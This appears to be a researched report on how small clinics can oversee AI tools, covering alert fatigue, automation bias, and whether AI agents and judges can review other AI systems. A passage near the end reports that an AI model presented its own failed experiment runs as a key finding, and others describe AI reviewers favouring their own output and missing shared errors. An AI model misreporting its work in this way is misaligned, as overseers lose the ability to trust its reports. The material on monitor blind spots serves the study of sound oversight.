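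Most organisations receive far fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a median of roughly 100 a day and nearly 1,000 in the largest environments, though it notes that no standard benchmark exists. The supercomputing centre's figure is much higher partly because it counts raw alerts, including some that a router handled without human involvement.

Having a dedicated team helps. Over 20 years the centre recorded 227 successful attacks, and staff detected two-thirds of them on the day they happened. But the investigations took 53 days on average and most needed more than one analyst, and a clinic has nobody to spare for that much work.

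*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well analysts judge the alarms they do look at. Twelve analysts at a European security operations centre (SOC) had half an hour to decide whether each of six alarms from their employer's records was real and explain why, using their normal tools. They got 83% of the decisions right, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Two of the alarms were real threats, and the analysts recognised them in 19 of 24 attempts.

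The study covered one team working under time pressure on cases the researchers had picked, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The weak explanations still matter because whoever oversees an AI system has to decide what to fix and answer for the result, and a correct guess helps little with either. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations, and one participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest.

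The easiest case was a scheduled scan by the organisation's own equipment. All 12 analysts recognised it as harmless and eight could explain why, largely because the company's asset database identified the machine. In other cases, analysts complained that information was missing when it was in the logs or the database and they hadn't found it in time. This is a good reason for a clinic to keep an up-to-date inventory of AI tools and a dated list of changes to records, laboratories and templates, both of which an office manager can maintain.

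### How rare alarms affect judgement

The studies of working analysts can't separate the effect of false alarms from everything else that goes on in a SOC. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) isolated that effect in a simulation with 52 volunteers recruited through computing courses, mailing lists and an IT security office. Each volunteer had to decide which of 50 alarms about suspicious logins to pass to a senior analyst. Half of the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other.

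| Median result | Half false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Alarms passed on that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The PPV formula can account for the difference in the second row, which could be mistaken for a serious loss of judgement. If someone passes on 78% of real alarms and 20% of false ones, 80% of the alarms they pass on will be real when half of all alarms are real, but only 39% when 14% are. The two groups averaged 80% and 42%. Participants in both groups also classified about three-quarters of the alarms correctly. So the extra false alarms took up participants' time but did not clearly make them worse at telling real alarms from false ones.

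This result offers little reassurance, because the task lasted under an hour and people had nothing else to do. About 98% of the clinic's alarms would also be false, a much higher rate than the experiment tested. The same article cites work by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails when 99% of the messages were harmless. It also describes experiments in which people who learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to it at about that rate. If the pattern continued down to 2%, staff would respond to about one alarm in fifty and would most likely miss both real failures.

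### The Target breach

In November 2013 attackers broke into the network of Target, a large US retailer, reportedly with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Target had security teams in Bangalore and Minneapolis and had recently installed a $1.6 million system from FireEye to detect malicious software. Auditors had certified that it met the payment card industry's security standard two months before the breach.

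The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach from press reports and expert analyses. On 30 November the attackers installed a program for moving stolen card data out of the network, and updated it around midnight on 2 December. FireEye's system raised an urgent alert each time. Target's antivirus software had already flagged the same server around 28 November. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's team in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

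Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014) quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, which found that the alerts came before the attackers began copying data out. Target learned of the breach only when the US Justice Department contacted it on 12 December. By then the attackers had been copying data for about ten days. They took details of 40 million payment cards and personal information about up to 70 million customers.

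It is less certain why the Minneapolis team did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the alarm. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) reports that experts who spoke to Reuters at the time found that understandable. It also mentions a breach at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, where staff took almost 60,000 alarms for false positives. Alert fatigue is a plausible explanation for Target too, but an unclear division of responsibility between two teams on different continents could have had the same result.

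FireEye's system could also have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's staff had turned this function off. The experts told Reuters that most customers did the same, because the system sometimes flagged harmless files as malicious and could block a company's email and web traffic. A clinic would face the same choice if its dashboard could automatically pause a failing AI tool. At ten false alarms a month, the software would switch off a working tool about every three days, and staff would soon disable the function.

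### Remedies with measured effects

Removing irrelevant alerts has a modest measured effect on how staff respond to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which a children's hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which its pharmacists overrode 86% of the remaining alerts, down from 93%. The lower override rate does not show that they had started to accept the important ones.

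Suppressing repeated alerts follows more directly from Ancker's results, but the team did not test it. It can also hide correct alerts, as muting repeated sepsis alerts at Tufts hid some. A safer dashboard would hold back a repeated alarm only while the figure stays about the same, and send a new one if it gets worse.

Ranking has better evidence, at least in tests on stored data. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, scored security alerts with five simple rules. An alert ranks higher if:

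- the detection rule behind it has a high severity level
- many other alerts affect the same computer or user at about the same time
- those alerts are of several different types
- alerts of its type are rare
- it does not recur at regular intervals, as alerts from routine automated jobs do.

If combined rules rank the alerts, analysts can start at the top of the list and stop when they run out of time. Across eight sets of alerts, the combined rules had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. The rules need no training data and very little computing power, and anyone can see why an alert scored highly.

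Seven of the eight datasets appear to come from test networks, and even if they did not, much of the evidence would still come from simulated attacks, so results in ordinary use could be worse. The study measured the order of the alerts, not what analysts did with them. SOCs that use similar methods have reported large gains, including one where the share of correct alerts rose from 7% to 33%, but Uetz and colleagues regard such reports as anecdotal.

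Some of these rules would suit AI monitoring. If, in the same week, an AI scribe's notes suddenly become shorter, doctors edit them more and medication corrections rise, the combination deserves more attention than any one of the changes. But a gradual loss of accuracy in a single patient group would not trigger the rules about clusters, and could stay at the bottom of the list for months. Ranking helps most when there are too many alerts to read. A clinic that gets ten a month can read them all, but has difficulty taking the tenth as seriously as the first.

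Tuning means changing the rules and limits so that fewer false alarms arise. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) relays the criticism that machine-learning filters are "end of pipe" solutions, which deal with poor alerts after they arise instead of preventing them. In the controlled experiment, participants with the lower false alarm rate finished about five minutes sooner per 50 alarms and missed no more of the real ones. But the experiment compared two artificial sets of alarms and did not test whether anybody could tune a real system that well. Uetz and colleagues say that tuning often isn't possible, because the software doesn't allow it, the analysts lack the expertise, or harmless and hostile activity look the same without more context.

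### Who does the tuning at a small site

In the SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues studied, analysts did most of the tuning themselves, using what they knew of the organisation's normal activity. Their knowledge was sometimes incomplete, and one team spent time on a burst of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool colleagues had installed without telling them. Outside security providers depended on what their clients chose to share, and some of their analysts raised alarms they doubted as a precaution.

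A clinic without an analyst can still do part of the work. The person responsible can record the date, measure and cause of every alarm, and how long the cause took to find. After a year the clinic has about 120 entries, which may show that a third of the alarms came from one check that has never found anything. The same person can tell the supplier in advance about new laboratory codes or template changes.

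Deciding how far to loosen a limit is much harder. With one or two real failures a year, the clinic can't tell from its own log whether a looser limit would have missed one. Thirty clinics with the same tools would have between 30 and 60 failures a year to learn from, so a supplier or shared expert who can see all their logs should make this decision. If nobody does, the office manager will probably turn off whichever alarm is most annoying.

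Much of the reduction can come from testing less often, without changing the limits. The clinic in the example makes 12,000 checks a year because it tests every measure in every subgroup weekly. At a hospital with 66 sepsis cases a year, a week adds about one new case, so most of those checks repeat the previous one. If the dashboard tested the figures for all patients monthly and the four subgroups quarterly, it would make 1,400 checks and raise about 14 false alarms a year. Simple checks for outages and missing data could still run daily, since they rarely give false alarms. A supplier could build this schedule into its standard template. Someone with clinical responsibility would still have to accept that a fault affecting only one subgroup might go unreported for up to three months, and decide whether any of the tools is too dangerous to allow that delay.

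## Whether staff catch the tool's mistakes

Cutting false alarms makes a dashboard easier to use, but staff who trust it may stop checking for themselves. This is called automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when a nurse gives the dose the software recommends even though the chart shows failing kidneys. In an error of omission, someone does nothing because the software raised no alert, as when a doctor doesn't consider sepsis because the patient's score is low.

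*Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites aviation research by Skitka and colleagues. They argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they already have. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, also warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

Nearly all the experiments on automation bias in medicine test clinicians who use an AI system's advice on single cases, not people who oversee the system.

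### Acting on wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

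| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems hospitals use. The two columns also cover different mammograms, so harder images could explain part of the gap.

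*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Swedish primary care. In it, 259 doctors and medical students assessed 21 photographs of eardrums, first without help and then with probabilities from an invented AI system, which was wrong about three of them. The wrong advice lowered accuracy on those three from 41% to 25%. With the AI's help, participants got 83% of the other 18 right, and their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% because the AI was usually right.

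The staff who would oversee an AI system at a small clinic may have more in common with nurses than with radiologists. For *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases. For each case, they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and rated how much they trusted it. Only ten of the 21 recommendations were correct. After each case, participants learned whether the AI had been right and won or lost points accordingly.

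Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, yet they accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected about one in six of the correct ones, although that figure includes some cases where they ran out of time. These averages do not prove that any individual noticed an error and accepted it anyway. The panel company also did not verify participants' licences, and no patients were at risk. Still, a clinic would be unwise to assume that staff who doubt an output will act on their doubts. A rule is safer, such as requiring anyone who doubts a drafted note to check it against the recording before signing.

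### When the tool is silent

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how well mammogram readers catch cancers that a commercial AI system misses. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same images with the system, which marked suspicious areas. The team had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. Median sensitivity on those cancers fell from 71% to 39%, so a typical reader found about ten of them alone and five or six with the AI.

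The readers handled false prompts much better. Among 14 healthy cases in which the AI had marked something, they correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% without it. The cancers the AI missed therefore harmed readers' accuracy, while its false prompts seemed to do no harm. Both changes could also have occurred because readers generally called fewer images suspicious in the second round. Every reader worked without AI first, so the design can't rule this out. Eye tracking gives some evidence against that explanation. Readers moved their gaze between points slightly less often on the cancers the AI missed, and their viewing behaviour changed only when the AI was wrong.

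In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard two readers. If readers had missed many more cancers because the AI didn't flag them, more cancers should have appeared before the next screening. These cancers appeared in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it, and readers with AI also found more cancers at the screening itself. The lack of a flag can badly mislead a reader in a single case but still do little harm overall if the tool rarely misses anything.

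A governance dashboard at a small site does not meet that condition. Take again the hospital with 66 sepsis cases a year, and suppose its manager thinks there is a 20% chance that an update has cut the model's sensitivity from 60% to 45%. Even with a year of cases before the update and a year after it, the test described earlier has only about a 41% chance of detecting such a fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the dashboard stays green, the remaining chance that the model has deteriorated is

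(0.20 × 0.594) / (0.20 × 0.594 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.135

or about 14%. The manager has waited a year for a reduction from 20% to 14%. At MetroHealth, with its far larger number of cases, the same green light would all but rule out the fall.

Errors of omission are therefore the greater worry for a dashboard that shows green. A false red light may waste an afternoon or lead someone to pause a working tool, but somebody will look into it and can discover the mistake, whereas a false green light gives nobody a reason to look. Suppliers could easily reduce this risk by showing grey, with a note that there are too few cases to judge, until a measure has enough data to support green. Many of a small clinic's lights would then stay grey for years, which is less reassuring than green but more accurate.

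Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, draws a similar lesson from Taib's results. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which she writes that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI system may overlook changes after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local images. A small hospital would probably need help assembling that set.

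Suppliers can also set the tool to miss fewer cases, but it then shows more prompts. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on images with no prompts and 34 seconds on those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Taib's team therefore wants suppliers to reduce misses without adding prompts, which may require a better model rather than a lower threshold.

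### Automation bias or false information

A clinic that cannot hire an expert could instead train its staff to check the tool's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a mid-2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers gave one group the unaltered recommendations and inserted serious errors into three of the six for the other group.

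Assessors scored each physician's reasoning without knowing the physician's group. The group given ChatGPT answers with errors averaged 73.3%, and the other group averaged 84.9%. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the altered cases by about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger.

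The trial shows that training did not make these physicians immune to the tool's mistakes, but it can't show whether training helped, because everybody had taken the course. More fundamentally, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result shows the ordinary effect of false information rather than a bias towards automated tools. A doctor who receives a wrong laboratory result will also reason less well, even without a bias towards laboratories.

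The trial cannot show whether automation bias caused the harm, because both groups got their advice from ChatGPT and only its accuracy differed. It also had no group without advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong recommendations with any help from correct ones. A better design would give physicians identical advice, some of it wrong, and randomly attribute it to an AI system, a senior colleague or no particular source. A further group would work without advice, and the researchers would record what everyone looked up before answering. If wrong advice did more harm under the AI label, or people checked it less, that would be evidence of automation bias, while finding no difference between labels would support Zwaan and colleagues.

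Part of this experiment has already been done. Sánchez describes a 2021 study in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This supports Zwaan and colleagues' explanation for errors of commission. Their explanation fits Taib's results less easily, because a missing prompt gives the reader no false statement to believe. However, silence from a trusted colleague might well have the same effect as a missing prompt.

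Warning a clinic's staff about AI in particular makes sense only if they trust it more than other sources, which is disputed. Giving them a second source of evidence, such as the recording of a visit or last month's laboratory figures, should help either way.

### Who resists wrong advice

Several studies found that people deferred to the tool much less. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. These numbers are small, and the result covers aneurysms the AI wrongly marked, not ones it missed.

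The Swedish eardrum study gives less clear evidence on whether experience helps. By the measure that Hedman and colleagues chose, the AI misled the most experienced doctors least. Yet on the three images with wrong advice, the accuracy of doctors with at least 11 years' experience fell 20 points, from 56% to 36%, while that of medical students fell 18 points, from 35% to 17%. The senior doctors were still more accurate after the wrong advice mainly because they had been more accurate before it.

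Specialists may also rely too little on AI. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2025 study by Küper and others, in which 223 dermatologists followed correct AI advice more often than wrong advice but mostly kept to their own judgement. Relying so little on AI protects patients from a bad tool, but it also deprives them of some of the benefit of a good one.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in ordinary care of PreA, a chatbot that assisted medical consultations. If doctors had simply copied PreA's assessments, their notes should have looked different from those of doctors without it, but a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This suggests that doctors did not copy wholesale, but the test would not reveal a doctor who accepted one wrong statement in fifty notes, which is the kind of failure that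 oversight has to catch.

*Black Box Warning* cites a less reassuring study of older software that interprets heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the software's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in a tenth of cases this led to unnecessary drugs.

### Explanations

Staff might find an output's faults more easily if they could see the reasons for it. Xu and colleagues tested this in an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, and the physicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses for a skin disease. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw similar images, a heat map or a written explanation from a language model.

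Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more closely, whether or not it was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and 14.6% with the answer alone, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). They also often became more confident in their wrong answers. Physicians resisted bad explanations, but good ones didn't clearly help them. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

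Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that people who did worst unaided deferred most to the AI, and that people deferred more if they saw its advice before forming their own view. A clinician usually has a diagnosis in mind to compare with the AI's explanation, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

This matters for dashboards because expertise is specific to the task. A physician with 30 years of practice may know no more about drift than the lay participants knew about moles. If the dashboard shows a fluent paragraph saying that a fall in accuracy "reflects seasonal variation", the physician may not know enough to question it.

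The format of an explanation also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's reasoning step by step were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Some of this benefit came from better advice rather than from seeing the explanation, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when the model gave a faulty step-by-step explanation, and about as often when it gave little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses was worse, because at least 63% followed its first suggestion when that was wrong.

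Citations can mislead for a similar reason. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then with an AI system that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so part of the gap may be due to some of the AI's errors being especially plausible. Relying on supported answers was also partly reasonable, since they were more often correct. But staff could likewise accept a mistaken monitoring report because it is full of charts and references.

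A short warning about a particular case may help more than a long justification. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated much of Qazi's design with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 14 points. The result supports showing doubt where a reader will notice it, but the published summary does not give separate results for wrong recommendations that carried a green light.

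### Loss of skill

Even staff who catch errors now may become worse at it. The main evidence is the colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan cite, in which doctors working without AI found adenomas less often once they had begun using it for other procedures. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared 795 procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 such procedures in the three months after. The detection rate fell by six percentage points, and the fall remained associated with AI exposure after statistical adjustment.

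The study was not randomised, and seasonal changes could still explain some of the fall. Three months is too short to show whether any loss lasts. The doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention when the AI was off, in which case they might recover quickly.

The loss also has to be weighed against the gain while the AI is on. Two randomised trials found that similar systems raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If the six-point fall is real and these figures apply to the same centres, which is a large assumption, overall detection rises once doctors use the AI in more than roughly 30 to 40% of procedures. A hospital that uses it nearly every time would then detect more overall but would be worse prepared for an outage.

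Even an office manager with no statistical skill can lose the habit of reading records and talking to the people who use the tool. A clinic may drop its quarterly chart review because the dashboard seems to make it unnecessary. Sánchez suggests periodically checking how well clinicians perform without AI, though nobody yet knows how often to do this or how large a change the checks could detect.

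### From single cases to a dashboard

No experiment described here tested a manager reading a governance dashboard, so the percentages don't transfer to that task. A radiologist in a study judges an image within minutes and usually alone, whereas a manager can wait a week, ring the supplier or ask the ward. But a manager gets far less feedback than Choudhury's nurses, who learned the right answer after every case. A direct test would give one group of managers simulated dashboards, some of them green while a tool was failing, and compare how often they found the fault with how often a second group did using only complaints and patient records.

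Checking individual cases carefully may not reveal a failing system either. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of US hospitals used the first version of Epic's sepsis model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations, they found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw those alerts one patient at a time, so even attentive ones had no good way to judge the overall rate of false alerts, which a dashboard can track.

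A dashboard that relies on clinicians' corrections can miss a rise in errors if the clinicians become less vigilant. Suppose a clinic measures its AI scribe by how often doctors correct a medication. At first, two notes in every hundred contain a wrong medication and doctors catch 80% of them, so the dashboard shows 1.6 corrections per hundred notes. A year later, the scribe makes four such errors per hundred notes, but the doctors have come to trust it and catch only 40%. The dashboard still shows 1.6 and raises no alert, although the number of errors that reach patients' files has risen from 0.4 to 2.4 per hundred notes.

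The clinic can guard against this only with a check that does not depend on the doctors' vigilance, such as having someone else compare a monthly sample of notes with the recordings. That takes time but no statistical training. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane suggests a less time-consuming addition for radiologists, who would form their own reading before opening the AI's and write one line whenever the two disagree. After a year, the log would show where the tool tends to fail on that department's own patients. A clinic could do the same with most tools that give a yes-or-no answer, but it would work less well for a scribe, because few doctors will write their own note first.

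## Whether an AI reviewer can replace the expert

Comparing notes with recordings every month is dull work that an AI system can do in seconds. The newest argument for tools is that an AI agent can also investigate a dashboard's warnings and write the verdicts that the dashboard leaves to a person. An AI agent is a language model that can search records and operate other software. If its verdicts are reliable, a small clinic that cannot hire an expert may not need one.

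### From alert to verdict

Developers have mostly built such agents for security operations centres. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a typical division of work. One agent chooses a line of investigation, others query the logs and outside databases, and a last one combines the evidence into a decision. For a clinic with an AI scribe, the steps might look like this:

1. Alert. The dashboard reports that medication corrections have risen from one to four per hundred notes.
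2. Evidence. The agent looks up when the rise began, which clinics it affects and what else changed that week. It finds that all the affected notes use a new template.
3. Verdict. The agent writes that the template is probably dropping the dose field and that the scribe itself has not changed. It cites the records behind each statement.
4. Challenge. In some designs, a second agent looks for evidence against the verdict, and a third decides between them or asks for more evidence.
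5. Escalation. The agent closes the alert or passes it to a person with a recommendation, such as going back to the old template.

The worst mistake is to close a real alert, because nobody may ever look at it again. There seems to be no published test of agents on alerts about an AI system's performance. The nearest evidence comes from security alerts and from AI systems that grade clinical text.

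### Security alerts

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98% of alerts correctly in one dataset and 97% in another. But the second dataset contained only five real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 62%.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, apparently the same one, that gives the agent a relevant recording of network traffic. The researchers built a harder test in which the agent starts with only the alert and must decide what to search for in four days of logs. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to an attack. The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

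Two of the reasons would also apply to a clinic. First, the agents often treated an empty search as a sign of safety. One design dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An agent that searches a clinic's change log will also find nothing if nobody has kept the log up to date. Second, asking an agent to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. One self-reviewing design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132.

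The team then designed AIDA, a system in which separate agents investigate, challenge and judge. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed only 3.1% of attacks and sent 18.4% of alerts to a person. It did nearly as well with a small model that anyone can download, so a clinic might not have to send its data to an outside AI company.

This is a large improvement, but the team measured it on the same alerts that had revealed the faults AIDA was meant to fix. Most of the attacks were also easy to separate from the harmless alerts, because two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have chosen that filter without knowing which alerts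 were attacks. Still, the test is weak evidence of how AIDA would handle harmless alerts that look just like real attacks, which take up so much of human analysts' time.

If a clinic's AI tools have two real failures a year, an agent that misses 40% of failures would wrongly close almost one a year. An agent that misses 3% would wrongly close about one every 16 years. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the true miss rate of agents that oversee AI tools.

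Evidence on time saved is even weaker. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an agent cut average handling time from 7.5 to 6 minutes, but only in a simulation with six invented alerts.

### Clinical text

AI graders of clinical text often agree with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported agreement rates, which ranged from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%. In *WER is Unaware* (2025), an AI judge assessed how much speech-recognition errors distorted the clinical meaning of a conversation. It got 90% of 50 cases right, while two clinicians got 94% and 80%.

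Experts also disagree with one another, and AI reviewers look better when that is taken into account. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared a jury of language models with expert panels that had scored the same diagnoses. The jury's safety scores correlated with the panels' scores at 0.52, compared with 0.29 for a second set of human panels. The 0.29 figure is rough because the second panels scored only 30 cases, but an AI grader may well be as consistent as a second clinician on tasks like this.

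An AI judge can do well on average and still have a serious weakness, though. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which the best of five AI judges matched clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found such a weakness in a direct test of AI overseeing AI scribes. The team put one known error into each copy of accurate notes and asked eight versions of an AI judge to compare the notes with the transcript. Fox works for Composo, whose own judge the team also tested.

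| Type of error | How often the judge scored the flawed note below the accurate one |
|---|---|
| Added or altered content | 79–94% |
| Missing content | 50–63% |

Guessing would give 50%. In real use, a judge sees one note with no accurate copy beside it, and in that setting none of the eight judges could usefully separate notes with omissions from complete ones. Yet omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three published audits of scribes. Judges probably struggle with omissions because there is no text to check, whereas they can look up an invented statement in the transcript.

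Changing the wording or asking eight times did not solve the problem. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of accurate notes. Another version, which used less computing power, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Better results are probably possible, because these judges used modest computing power and a model from another family caught about a fifth of omissions with an ordinary prompt.

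If a clinic writes 1,000 notes a month and 100 of them lack something important, the cheaper version would flag 37 of those and 56 accurate ones. Someone would have to read the 93 flagged notes, and the other 63 incomplete notes would be missed. That is still useful to a clinic that reads none. Human reviewers are not clearly better, since physicians in another study caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. But when Fox and colleagues tested notes from commercial scribes, none of the limits they had set on their own test notes still worked, so a clinic would need someone to reset them.

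A small organisation should avoid using the same model to write and grade answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI systems ranked answers to doctors' questions without being told which model had written them. GPT-5.5 ranked its own answers so highly that its rankings had a slightly negative correlation (−0.20) with those of human specialists. The correlation was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8.

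### The rest of an expert's job

An expert also has to plan an investigation, notice when the data are wrong and decide which finding is important. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on such tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it applies to staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a weakness in a reviewer.

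In the previous round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent at a clinic could make the same mistake by reporting that the scribe has got worse when a faulty microphone is cutting recordings short.

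Epoch's standard is demanding, and its tasks are research, not monitoring. A small clinic's alternative to the agent would be an office manager, who would do worse than Fable 5.2 on most of Epoch's tasks. Models are also improving quickly, and Epoch already has them do part of its routine chart-making. But a report that is 82% right is safe only if its reader can find the errors. The office manager could check whether a template changed on the date the agent gives, but not whether the agent chose a sensible statistical test.

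### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer helps only with errors that it does not share with the system it reviews. If an AI scribe makes an error in 5% of notes and the reviewer misses 20% of those errors, 1% of notes are filed with an undetected error (0.05 × 0.20). If the two systems are built alike and the reviewer misses 70% of the errors, the figure rises to 3.5%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of cases in which two models make the same yes-or-no mistake:

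shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 5% and 20%, a correlation of 0.3 gives

0.01 + 0.3 × 0.218 × 0.4 = 0.036

or 3.6%, about the same as in the example of two systems built alike. A correlation of 0.46 would be enough for the reviewer to miss every one of the scribe's errors.

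Measured correlations are in this range. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false statements, then compared the models in pairs. With one of their methods, which reads a model's internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. A reviewer that reads the first system's answer before judging may share even more of its errors.

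Other studies use different measures but also find a large overlap:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models coincided more, even when they came from different companies.
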